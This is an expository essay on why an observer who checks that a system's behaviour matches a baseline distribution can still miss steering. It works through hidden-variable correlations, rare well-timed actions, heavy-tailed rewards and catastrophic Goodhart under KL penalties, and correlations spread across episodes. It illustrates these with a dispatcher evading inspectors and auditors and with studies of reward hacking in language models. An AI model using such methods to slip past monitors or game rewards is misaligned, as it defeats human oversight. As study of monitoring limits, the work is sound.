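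The order of the layers matters too, because the proof can't be run in reverse to show that divergence never falls. A Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain, but Cover explains that the backward steps have different probabilities under the two distributions, so the term that cancelled in the forward direction no longer cancels. This is why the two people looking at the knocked marble disagreed about its past, although they agreed about how knocks work.

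A real system can break the order by reacting to events as they happen. Suppose the inspectors toss a coin to choose their position for each of the ten morning vans, then repeat those positions in the same order for the ten afternoon vans. The dispatcher also tosses a coin to route each morning van, then works out the inspectors' afternoon positions from the morning's stops and sends each afternoon van the other way. The day's log still has exactly the fair-coin distribution, but the inspectors stop five vans on average instead of ten. The log is not a first layer, because its second half comes after the morning's stops and depends on them. If the auditor adds those stops to the record, the divergence is 10 bits a day.

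## Choosing among equally typical paths

The proof fails if something that affects the outcome is correlated with the system's choices, as a two-bit example shows. An agent takes an action T, which is 0 or 1, and the baseline for T is a fair coin. Another fair bit, Z, is hidden from the observer. The agent succeeds when T equals Z.

An agent who chooses T by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time. An agent who knows Z can set T equal to Z and succeed every time. Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so T is too, and if the values of Z are independent across rounds, so are the values of T. An observer who sees only T then can't tell the two agents apart, however many rounds they watch.

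Both actions are equally typical under the baseline, and the agent picks whichever is useful that day. The dispatcher whose friend always phones ahead does the same twenty times a day, but aims to differ from the inspectors. An insider who trades on secret news can have the same advantage, as can someone who uses a secret key to hide a watermark in a text's word choices.

### The missing bit

The observer compares single actions, but the outcome depends on the pair (T, Z). Under the baseline, the four possible pairs each have probability 1/4. With the informed agent, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each with probability 1/2. The divergence between these joint distributions is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, although T and Z each have zero divergence on their own.

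The same accounting works in general. Suppose that T and Z are independent under the baseline, so that P(t,z) = P(t)P(z), and that the system doesn't change the distribution of Z, so that Q(z) = P(z). Since Q(z) and P(z) are the same number, one can replace the other:

Q(t,z) / [P(t)P(z)] = [Q(t) / P(t)] × [Q(t,z) / (Q(t)Q(z))]

Taking logarithms and averaging with Q's probabilities gives

D(Q(t,z)‖P(t,z)) = D(Q(t)‖P(t)) + I(T;Z)

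An exact match in T makes the first term on the right zero, but the mutual information I(T;Z) can still be positive. If the outcome depends only on T, Z and chance, then by the data-processing inequality it can diverge from its baseline by at most I(T;Z) bits.

The observer can put an upper limit on the mutual information between T and Z without knowing what Z is. Mutual information is the entropy of T minus the entropy that remains once Z is known, so it can't exceed the entropy of T. If T matches the baseline, its entropy is the baseline's, so twenty fair tosses a day allow at most 20 bits. If the honest coin came up north nine times in ten, the limit would be 0.47 bits per van, or 9.4 bits a day. The limit also reflects the number of typical paths to choose from, roughly 2⁴⁷ for a hundred vans with that coin. A deterministic baseline has no entropy, so a dispatcher who follows a published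 rota exactly can't use any information from a friend among the inspectors.

The ceiling can't always be reached. Suppose the honest coin picks north nine times in ten and the inspectors still choose their road with a fair coin. A dispatcher who always knows where the inspectors are must still send nine vans in ten north to match the baseline. The best plan is to send vans south only when the inspectors are on the north road. This gets 60% of vans through instead of 50%, and the mutual information is 0.11 bits per van, well below the ceiling of 0.47.

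The entropy limit also depends on T and Z being independent under the baseline. Suppose the baseline is an honest clerk who copies Z into a ledger, while a dishonest clerk always writes the opposite digit. Both ledgers look like fair coin tosses. But every pair of Z and ledger entry that the dishonest clerk produces has probability zero under the baseline, so the joint divergence is infinite even though a ledger entry has only one bit of entropy.

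### What a bit can buy

Mutual information measures how much an agent could optimise, but the agent may not use it to succeed. An agent who misunderstands the game and always sets T to the opposite of Z has one bit of mutual information between T and Z but never succeeds. An agent who sets T by copying a fair bit unrelated to Z has one bit of mutual information with that bit and succeeds half the time, like the coin.

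Even a small fraction of a bit can matter. In the coin game, a success rate of p requires at least 1 − H(p) bits per round, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A hundredth of a bit per round is enough to raise the success rate from 50% to almost 56%, which would let a gambler make money quickly on even-money bets.

The last bit can also be worth more than the earlier ones. Suppose a lock has a twenty-bit password chosen by coin tosses. An agent who knows nineteen of the bits and guesses the last opens the lock half the time, compared with about once in a million for random typing. The outcome then diverges from its baseline by 9 bits. Learning the twentieth bit raises the divergence to 20, an increase of 11 bits from one bit of information. This doesn't exceed the ceiling, because the first nineteen bits had produced only 9 bits of divergence.

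### The same limit in control theory

In engineering, the corresponding question is how much a controller gains by looking at the thing it controls. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answered it for a system that starts in a random state X and moves to a state X′ after the controller applies a setting C. They measured control by how far the entropy falls from X to X′, since a controller that holds a system near a target has to reduce the spread of its possible states. A blind controller (engineers say "open-loop") chooses C independently of X, while a sighted or "closed-loop" one lets C depend on it. Their theorem is

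H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind controller could achieve. Each bit of information about the state therefore raises the limit on entropy reduction by one bit.

Their first illustration is essentially the coin-and-hidden-bit game. The system is a single bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. If X is the hidden bit and C is the agent's action, the resulting bit X′ is 0 exactly when X and C agree. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because flipping an unknown bit leaves it just as unknown. A sighted controller can make X′ 0 every time, which removes the whole bit of entropy.

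Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof, which treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions when the controller chose a particular setting c. On those occasions X has some narrower distribution, and c acts on it exactly as it would if a blind controller had picked c. The entropy therefore falls by at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over all the settings gives

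H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind

Knowing the setting C doesn't increase uncertainty about X′ on average, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C.

The narrower distribution of X could be almost anything, so ΔH_blind has to be the largest entropy reduction a blind controller could achieve from *any* starting distribution. This can make the bound very loose, but it is tight for the bit-flipping controller if X starts as a fair bit, even with an imperfect sensor. If the sensor misreads the bit one time in a hundred, X′ is 0 99% of the time, and the entropy falls by 0.92 bits, which equals the mutual information.

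Touchette and Lloyd also analysed a controller that takes a noisy reading of how far a system is from its target and subtracts the reading. Suppose a boat drifts off its line by a normally distributed distance with variance 1, and the error in the helmsman's instrument has the same variance. The reading carries half a bit of information about the drift. If the helmsman corrects by the full reading, the instrument's error replaces the drift, so the variance is still 1. Touchette and Lloyd fix this by scaling the correction down. Here the right scale is one half, which cuts the variance to 0.5 and uses all the information in the reading.

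Now suppose a second helmsman makes random corrections without looking at the instrument. These corrections have exactly the same distribution as the first helmsman's, but the boat's variance rises to 1.5, three times that of the first boat.

Such limits also hold for measures other than entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to general convex cost functions.

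An agent with a much more complex task than copying a bit can still reach the entropy ceiling. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) considers a world with n states and m actions, where the agent tries to maximise the total of a reward that depends on the state. A policy lists the action to take in each state. If all possible rules for how actions change the state are equally likely beforehand, the optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about those rules. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits.

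There are mⁿ possible policies, so n log₂ m is also the entropy of a policy chosen uniformly at random. A policy can carry that much information only if its distribution is uniform. So to an observer who doesn't know the rules of the world, the best possible policy has exactly the same distribution as one chosen uniformly at random.

### Steering towards a goal

A fall in entropy shows that an outcome has become more predictable, but not that it has become better. A theorem from August 2026 therefore replaces entropy with the divergence between a goal distribution and the distribution of outcomes that the agent brings about. According to the theorem, steering towards a goal also requires information about the environment if the agent does better than it could without observing it.

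Suppose it rains on half of all days. An agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and its goal is to be outside with the right equipment for the weather. A blind agent, which can't observe the weather, can make the outcome perfectly predictable by always staying at home, so Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows blind agents a full bit of entropy reduction. An agent who goes out properly equipped on 99% of days reduces the entropy by only 0.92 bits, so the theorem can't show that this agent ever looked at the weather.

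The newer theorem gives each agent a loss, which is zero if the outcome always has the goal distribution. In this example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of success, averaged over wet and dry days. A blind agent does best by going out and tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. An agent who succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.014 bits.

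The difference between these losses, 0.986 bits, is not quite a lower bound on the agent's information about the weather, because an agent who takes the wrong equipment one day in a hundred needs only 0.919 bits. The theorem therefore includes a correction term. The correction disappears when the agent meets the goal exactly, and an agent who is always properly equipped must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

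The proof of the exact case uses a "blurred" copy of the agent, which takes each action as often as the agent does but without looking at the weather. An observer who records only the umbrella can't distinguish the two, so the blurred copy is a matched baseline. The data-processing inequality implies that, for each kind of weather, the two agents' actions diverge at least as much as their outcomes do. Averaged over the weather, the divergence between their actions is the mutual information between the agent's action and the weather, and the divergence between their outcomes is the blurred copy's loss. An agent that meets the goal exactly therefore needs at least as many bits of information about the weather as its blurred copy's loss in bits.

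The goal can be a mix of outcomes rather than a single one. A good poker player sometimes needs to bluff, call and fold in particular proportions, and an opponent could exploit a player who reduced entropy by always doing the same thing.

### One path of a hundred tosses

If the observer has only one path to examine, the agent doesn't need a random hidden bit. Suppose a lock has a hundred switches and opens for only one setting, which the agent knows. The agent sets the switches while claiming to toss a coin for each one.

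The observer might count the heads, then the pairs and triples, then the lengths of the runs. Suppose these tests together reject a fair coin only 5% of the time. A fair coin is equally likely to produce every string, so the tests must pass 95% of all strings, or about 1.2 × 10³⁰. An agent who can choose any passing string still has 99.9 of the original 100 bits of choice. Even if the observer requires exactly fifty heads, 96.3 bits remain.

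This calculation applies to any test of the string. To take ten bits away from the agent, the observer would have to reject all but one in 1,024 honest strings. The observer can do better only if they already have some idea which strings the agent might want, as the auditor did with twenty norths in a row.

If the combination never changed, a second day's log would help the observer, because the agent would have to enter the same string again. But if the owner resets the lock every night by tossing coins, and the agent learns the new combination each time, then every log is a new string of fair coin tosses. The logs match the baseline exactly, however many days the observer watches.

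### Adding the hidden bit to the record

A defender of the original claim can reply that the observer's record should have included Z. If the trajectory is the pair (T, Z) instead of T alone, it diverges from the baseline by 1 bit, so the coin game is not a counterexample to the theorem.

But, as with the auditor's log, the observer must then record everything the outcome depends on, including facts the system may have learned in ways the observer doesn't know about. Separate statistics for each variable aren't enough either. If one clerk recorded T perfectly and another recorded Z perfectly, each would report a fair coin, and the steering would appear only when someone compared the two records row by row.

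The observer could instead search for Z by comparing the log with many other records. Suppose the auditor at the depot collects about a million (2²⁰) candidate records, each with twenty effectively random entries. An honest dispatcher's log for one day has a 63% chance of matching at least one of them perfectly, so a perfect match doesn't show that the dispatcher used that record. After a second day, the chance of a false match over all forty vans falls to about one in a million. Searching a long list therefore takes little extra data if the dispatcher's information is perfect. It takes more if the friend is sometimes wrong, and it fails if the right record isn't on the list or if the dispatcher combines several records in a way the auditor doesn't try.

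A better defence is to make sure that the system can't know Z. If the inspectors toss their coin only after the vans have committed to a road, the choice of road can't depend on the result. The mutual information between the inspectors' positions and the log is then zero, whatever the dispatcher wants, so an exact match again rules out steering past the inspectors, even if the auditor has no record of where they stood.

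Alternatively, the auditor could toss the coins and give the dispatcher a list of roads to follow. The roads would still look random to anyone without the list, but the baseline would be deterministic for the auditor, who could easily spot any departure from it. Both remedies require the power to change how the depot works, whereas the original claim required only that somebody read the log. The list also has to cover every van, because if the dispatcher can still toss a coin for even one van a year, that van may be the only one carrying contraband.

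## Rare choices at pivotal moments

A dispatcher who chooses for only one van a year can still achieve a lot if that van is the one that matters. A system might do this while matching its baseline exactly, by timing its unusual actions well. Or it might miss the baseline by a margin too small for anyone to notice, which can still make a large difference if the stakes are high enough.

### An unusual action, well timed

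Suppose the inspectors now search every van on both roads, but nobody watches a farm track that also leads into town. The honest procedure sends one van in 1,000 down the track, at random. One van in 1,000 carries contraband, also at random, and the auditor's log doesn't record which. If each van counts as an episode, a van carrying contraband takes the track once in a million episodes. At 5,000 vans a year, contraband gets through about once in 200 years.

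A crooked dispatcher who knows what is in the vans sends those carrying contraband, and only those, down the track and tosses a fair coin to route the rest. The track still gets one van in 1,000. Because contraband turns up at random, the trips down the track are random too, and the log has exactly the baseline distribution however many vans it covers. But contraband now gets through once in every 1,000 vans, or five times a year.

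As in the game with the hidden bit, the log misses a divergence equal to the mutual information between the action and the hidden variable. The cargo settles whether a van takes the track, so this is the whole entropy of that choice:

0.001 log₂ 1,000 + 0.999 log₂ (1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits per van

In the coin game, a full bit only doubled the agent's success rate, whereas here about a ninetieth of a bit per van multiplies it by 1,000. The average is low because the 11.4 bits the dispatcher needs for each load of contraband are spread over 1,000 vans. If contraband were ten times rarer, the dispatcher could fill the rest of the track's quota with ordinary vans, and 0.0010 bits per van would be enough. So even a guarantee that the information per episode is tiny doesn't rule out perfect timing if the moments that matter are rare enough.

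The quota also limits the dispatcher. If one van in 100 carried contraband, only a tenth of those vans could take the track without exceeding the quota. If the honest procedure never used the track, a single trip would expose the dispatcher.

Adding the cargo to the record exposes the dispatcher quickly. A load of contraband on the track is 1,000 times as likely with this dispatcher as with an honest one. On average the first such load comes after 1,000 vans, or ten working weeks, and an honest dispatcher has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing one in that time. The auditor doesn't even have to open the vans on the track. With honest dispatch, the inspectors on the two roads should find contraband about five times a year, and the chance that they find none is 0.7%. (This second method works only if somebody knows how much contraband to expect.)

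### A small change in a tiny probability

The other kind of rare choice needs no secret knowledge. Suppose pulling a lever pays a billion units, and under the baseline a system pulls it in one episode in a billion. The expected payoff is 1 unit per episode. An agent that pulls the lever in one episode in a million raises the expected payoff to 1,000. The divergence from the baseline, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), is

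10⁻⁶ ln 1,000 + (1 − 10⁻⁶) ln [(1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − 10⁻⁹)] ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁶

The log records every pull, so nothing is hidden. The distributions differ very slightly, so the premise that they are exactly equal is false. The dispatcher who sent 51 of every 100 vans north diverged from a fair coin by 34 times that amount.

An observer would need on the order of a million episodes to notice. Each episode without a pull favours the baseline by only about one part in a million, so the observer learns almost nothing until the lever is pulled. The chance of having seen a pull is 63% after a million episodes and 95% after three million. A single pull multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 1,000.

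The general rule, which *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives as background, is that the number of samples needed to tell P from Q is roughly one over their Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ √(P(a)Q(a)). That is about two million episodes for the lever and 20,000 vans for the dispatcher who leans north. An observer who starts out trusting the system does not always need many more. In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) compare a source that never produces some event with one that produces it with probability ε. They find that about 1/ε samples are enough even for an observer who began by thinking the second source very unlikely, because one event rules out the first source.

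This helps little if the aim is to prevent the payoff, because the observer notices only when the agent pulls the lever, by which time the agent already has its billion.

An observer who can run the system at will, or look inside it, has other options. Researchers have developed several for language models because they worry that a harmful answer too rare to appear in testing will appear once millions of people use the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it chose the most likely word at each step, but with 74% at least once when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

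Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so they also built a deliberately unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activations. They sampled from this copy, which often gives harmful answers, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, where ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers. It requires access to the model's weights.

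The lever's probabilities are much smaller. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in models of one to four layers. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each conditional on the one before, and multiply the estimated probabilities. At this scale, existing methods that search for inputs triggering the event often find none and return zero, while one that recombines pieces of the model's activations tends to overestimate. For the lever, an estimate of zero would miss the agent, and an overestimate could make an innocent system look like an agent.

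Rare behaviour can also be predicted by extrapolating from smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test query is to produce some bad behaviour, then use the ten riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast risks at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. That would be accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. However, the method assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and small differences between queries can change the risk greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated that one insulting request had a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. Rewording it, with no attempt at trickery, raised the estimate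 to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

### Limits on the gain when payoffs are bounded

The data-processing inequality limits how far the probabilities of outcomes can move, but not how much those outcomes are worth. Inferring a small gain from a small divergence therefore requires an extra assumption about the payoffs.

The simplest assumption is that the payoffs are bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a divergence of D nats have a total variation distance of at most √(D/2). If utilities span a range R, their average can change by at most R times that distance, so

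gain ≤ R √(D/2)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives a bound of this form for language models trained to earn rewards. The bound gives an approximate version of the original claim, that for any fixed range of payoffs, the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

How small the divergence must be depends on the stakes. For the lever, R is a billion, so the bound allows a gain of 1.7 million units, although the true gain is only 999. To guarantee a gain below one unit with this bound, the auditor would have to show that the divergence is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats, which no realistic audit could do.

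Part of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality, which doesn't depend on how rare the event is. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version for yes-or-no events. If p and q are the event's probabilities under the two distributions, the divergence is at least (p − q)² divided by twice the larger of them. For the lever, this lowers the upper bound on the gain from 1.7 million to about 11,800, which is still twelve times too high. The refinement helps more when the event is rarer.

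A similar limit can hold even when payoffs are unbounded. Mroueh points out that most reward models for language models have no maximum score by construction, and proves that the gain is at most σ √(2D) when extreme scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. Here σ measures the spread of the scores. With the lever's divergence, the gain can't exceed 0.0034σ, even though the same divergence is enough to multiply the lever's expected payoff by 1,000.

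### Heavy tails

Which of these results holds depends on how quickly large payoffs become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᵗˣ, and light-tailed if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. Heights are light-tailed, while wealth and stock-market returns are usually heavy-tailed.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the baseline Q is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution P with mean above M and D(P‖Q) < ε (Theorem 1). An agent can therefore make its average gain as large as it likes while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline.

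The proof constructs P explicitly. Pick a high threshold t and scale up the probabilities of all payoffs above it until they total c/t, for some constant c. Scale down everything else to compensate. Each of the favoured payoffs is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. If F(t) is the baseline probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) ln [1/F(t)]

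If the tail is heavy, ln [1/F(t)] grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so raising the threshold drives the divergence to zero while the gain stays at c or above. This holds for any c, so the gain can be arbitrarily large.

For example, suppose the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1, so that the average payoff is 2. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of a billion, the agent gains about 2,000 with a divergence of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ nats. With a threshold of a trillion, the same gain requires only 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. If the tail were e⁻ˣ instead, ln [1/F(t)] would equal t, and the divergence would approach c as the threshold rose. A gain of 1,000 would then require about 1,000 nats.

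Theorem 2 covers light tails. If the divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and as the divergence goes to zero, so does the gain. The proof uses the fact that the way to raise a mean with the least divergence is to multiply the probability of each value x by e^(kx) and rescale, as in Cross and colleagues' example of an optimiser. With a light tail, a small k changes the mean only slightly, and k shrinks to zero along with the divergence. With a heavy tail, any positive k makes the sum of the multiplied probabilities infinite, so they can't be rescaled and the proof doesn't apply.

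These two theorems concern the distribution of payoffs, but an observer sees behaviour. Theorem 3 extends the first result to a system that acts step by step, such as a language model writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, when the payoff depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its payoff. Texts with the same payoff keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the old and new distributions of texts is no larger than the divergence between the old and new distributions of payoffs. The system then chooses each token according to its new probability given the text so far. The divergence can therefore be as small as one likes, even for an observer who reads every word, while the average payoff is enormous.

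The lever doesn't quite fit Theorem 1, because its payoff has a maximum and so its gain vanishes if the divergence becomes small enough. A heavy tail works like an endless supply of levers, each rarer and more valuable than the last. However little divergence the observer tolerates, some lever is valuable enough to make that divergence worth exploiting.

All of this limits approximate versions of the claim but not the exact one. With heavy-tailed payoffs, the largest possible gain is unlimited at any positive divergence from the baseline, but zero at an exact match, provided the baseline's average payoff is finite.

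Heavy tails also make good timing more valuable. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that picks one of n items whose values are independent and heavy-tailed. It picks the best item with a probability proportional to 1/ln n, and otherwise picks at random. Each item is equally likely to be the best, so the picks look exactly uniform to an observer who can't see the values.

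Suppose each item's value exceeds x with probability e^(−√x), which gives an average of 2. An agent choosing among n items picks the best one with probability 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. With a million items, the agent averages 17, and its choice carries 0.74 nats of information about the values. With a trillion items, it averages 31, and its choice carries 0.84 nats. As n grows, the average increases without limit, but the information never reaches 1 nat. So limiting mutual information, like limiting divergence, doesn't limit the gain when payoffs have heavy tails.

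### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues were interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original language model, hoping this will limit the damage from errors in the reward.

The score is V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. If V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed, the theorems imply that a trained model could get an enormous score with almost no divergence and no improvement in V. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But if very low values of V are as rare as very high ones, V can't get much worse either, because a tiny divergence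 barely changes the average of a light-tailed quantity (Theorem 2).

In 2024, researchers tested whether existing reward models had heavy tails. They used two reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They then used Starling alone to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The results mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

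Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. They then considered a model that behaves like Llama 99% of the time and outputs the best sequence from the search the other 1%. It would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average score. The divergence is so large because Llama would produce that sequence with a probability of around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. By a formula in Mroueh's paper, 13.35 nats would be enough to generate 1.7 million answers and keep the best. Occasionally outputting a very high-scoring sequence was therefore a very inefficient use of divergence on these models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

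In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made a heavy tail artificially. They raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10, which preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates the extremes. They trained a small language model on these rewards and used a stronger reward model to judge its answers. With a KL penalty, the scores given by the stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed, while the training reward kept climbing.

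In another experiment, they found heavy tails that nobody had built in. A model learned to produce token sequences that exploited weaknesses in a reward model, and could earn very high scores for nonsense. This made the tails of the rewards heavier, and under a KL penalty the scores from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. The 2024 tests are therefore less reassuring, because a reward can look light-tailed on ordinary text but much less so on the text an optimiser finds.

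High scores can be misleading for reasons other than heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is independent of the true value V and has a much heavier tail, demanding ever higher scores leaves the average V where it started. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the independence assumption. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to accompany small true values, and demanding higher scores drives the true value down to its minimum. When the error and the true value are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, the true value keeps rising, even if the two are correlated.

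*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for lighter-tailed errors but leaves heavy-tailed errors as an open problem for methods that rely on KL penalties. Zhang and colleagues replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outcomes whose probability has risen by a large factor. They prove that limiting this divergence limits the gain for a broad class of heavy tails. Using this limit prevented the collapse in both of their experiments.

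The order-2 Rényi divergence shows why this helps. It is the logarithm of Σ Q(a)²/P(a), where P is the baseline, so it averages the probability ratio itself where KL averages the ratio's logarithm. For the lever it is 0.0010 nats, about 170 times the KL divergence. If the payoff has a finite variance under the baseline, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

gain ≤ √[(Σ Q(a)²/P(a) − 1) × variance]

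For the lever this is √(0.000998 × 10⁹) = 999, which equals the gain. An approximate version of the claim therefore holds for some heavy-tailed distributions if the observer measures closeness this way. It fails for others, such as those with a tail like 1/x², because their variance is infinite and the bound then allows any gain.

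## Correlations that appear only across many episodes

When a payoff depends on several episodes together, a system can steer outcomes without heavy tails or secret knowledge. Suppose the inspectors stand on the north road all week, and a smuggler sends a machine into town in five parts, one a day, always in the first van. If the dispatcher tosses new coins every day, all five parts arrive in one week out of 32. If the dispatcher tosses coins only on Monday and copies that list until Friday, all five arrive in half of all weeks, although each day's log has exactly the baseline distribution.

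Here the week's log contains everything that varies and affects the outcome, with no friend among the inspectors and no hidden variable. The steering must therefore lie in correlations between the days.

### Splitting the divergence

Let Q be the joint distribution of a system's n episodes, Qᵢ the distribution of episode i alone, and P the baseline for a single episode. If the baseline episodes are independent, a whole series has baseline probability P(x₁)·…·P(xₙ). Multiplying and dividing by the system's own single-episode probabilities gives

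Q(x₁,…,xₙ) / [P(x₁)·…·P(xₙ)] = Q(x₁,…,xₙ) / [Q₁(x₁)·…·Qₙ(xₙ)] × [Q₁(x₁)/P(x₁)] × … × [Qₙ(xₙ)/P(xₙ)]

Now take logarithms and average with Q's probabilities. The first factor on the right becomes the total correlation. Each of the others involves only one episode, so its average is that episode's own divergence from the baseline:

D(Q‖P×…×P) = D(Q₁‖P) + … + D(Qₙ‖P) + total correlation

Polyanskiy and Wu conclude that the divergence of the whole series is at least the sum of the divergences of the separate episodes, and that the two are equal only if the system's episodes are independent. If each episode matches the baseline on its own, that sum is zero and only the total correlation among the episodes remains, so no outcome of the series can diverge from its baseline by more than the total correlation.

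For n fair coin tosses, the total correlation is n bits minus the entropy of the series. It measures how much less random the series is than n independent tosses would be.

### One toss reported ten times

If an agent tosses a private coin once and reports the result in ten successive episodes, each report is heads half the time, but the probability of ten heads rises from 1/1,024 (for independent tosses) to 1/2. No system that matches the baseline in each single episode can make ten heads more likely than that, because the first report must be heads, which happens only half the time.

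The series has one bit of entropy instead of ten, so its total correlation is nine bits. Each further copy adds one bit, as *Total Correlation*, a documentation page for the information-theory software package dit, shows by computing the first few cases.

Copying is only one possibility. Puccetti and Wang point out in *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) that several variables with given individual distributions can typically have infinitely many joint distributions. Independence is one of them, and an observer who checks episodes one at a time has no evidence for it over the others.

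### An even number of heads

Checking pairs of episodes would expose the copier, since honest tosses agree only half the time. So suppose the agent tosses nine coins honestly and sets the tenth so that the total number of heads is even. The tenth coin still shows heads half the time, because nine honest tosses are as likely to give an odd number of heads as an even one.

Any nine of the ten tosses are independent. The 512 strings with an even number of heads are equally likely, and each way of filling in nine places extends to exactly one of them. An observer missing any one record therefore sees what look like fair tosses, and the pattern appears only when the tenth record is included.

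The total correlation is 1 bit, however long the series. This barely helps an agent who wants ten heads, because the probability of that rises only to 1/512. But if the payoff depends on whether the number of heads is even, the agent has raised the probability of an even number from a half to 1, and the whole bit affects the outcome.

One bit of correlation spread over a long series can't improve most other payoffs much. Austin (2018) notes in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* that when total correlation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the joint distribution is close to an independent one, as measured by how much must change to turn one into the other. Here only one toss must change, because tossing the last coin again makes the series independent. A payoff that barely changes when one episode changes will therefore be almost the same under both distributions.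 Evenness is the opposite extreme, since changing any one toss reverses it.

Some patterns between copying and evenness pass checks on every pair, or every group of three, but fail checks on larger groups. *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1* (Berend, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) studies how likely "all heads" can be when every group of k tosses is exactly independent. For ten fair coins, the paper's formulas give a probability of at most 1/12 if the observer checks all pairs, 1/20 for all groups of three, and 1/512 for all groups of nine.

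To reach 1/12, the agent reports ten heads in one series out of twelve, five heads in random places in six series, and four heads in random places in the remaining five series. Any two tosses are then independent, and the number of heads has the same average and variance as with honest tosses, but ten heads comes up 85 times as often as it should.

### Payoffs that add up

An agent who earns £1 for each head gains nothing on average from correlations between tosses. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each of those depends only on one episode's distribution, so ten tosses still earn £5 on average. Likewise, the smuggler with the copying dispatcher still gets an average of 2.5 parts a week into town. If each part were worth a fixed sum by itself, the smuggler would have no reason to prefer that dispatcher.

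This requires each episode's payoff to depend on that episode's trajectory and on nothing else the system knows about. The dispatcher with a friend among the inspectors is trying to avoid stops. These add up across episodes, but whether each one happens also depends on where the inspectors are.

Bacchus and Grove (2013), surveying earlier work on utility in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state that an agent's preferences depend only on the separate distributions if and only if its utility is a sum of separate utilities. In their example, a person values being healthy and wealthy at 5, only healthy at 2, only wealthy at 1 and neither at 0. If health and wealth each have a probability of one half, the person's average utility is 2 when the two are independent and 2.5 when they always occur together.

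When the payoff isn't a sum over episodes, there are two joint distributions that agree on every single episode but differ in expected payoff. Fair coins give every series a positive probability, so the honest distribution can be shifted slightly in the direction from the worse of the two to the better. This raises the expected payoff without changing the distribution of any single episode. For fair coins, then, a single-episode match rules out steering towards a payoff only if that payoff is a sum over episodes.

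The simplest thing to steer is whether a count reaches a threshold. Honest tosses give eight or more heads out of ten about 5% of the time. Copying one toss across the whole series raises this to 50%. A cleverer agent can reach 62.5% by reporting exactly eight heads, in random places, in five series out of eight and no heads in the other three. It uses no more heads than the threshold requires, and none in series that will miss it.

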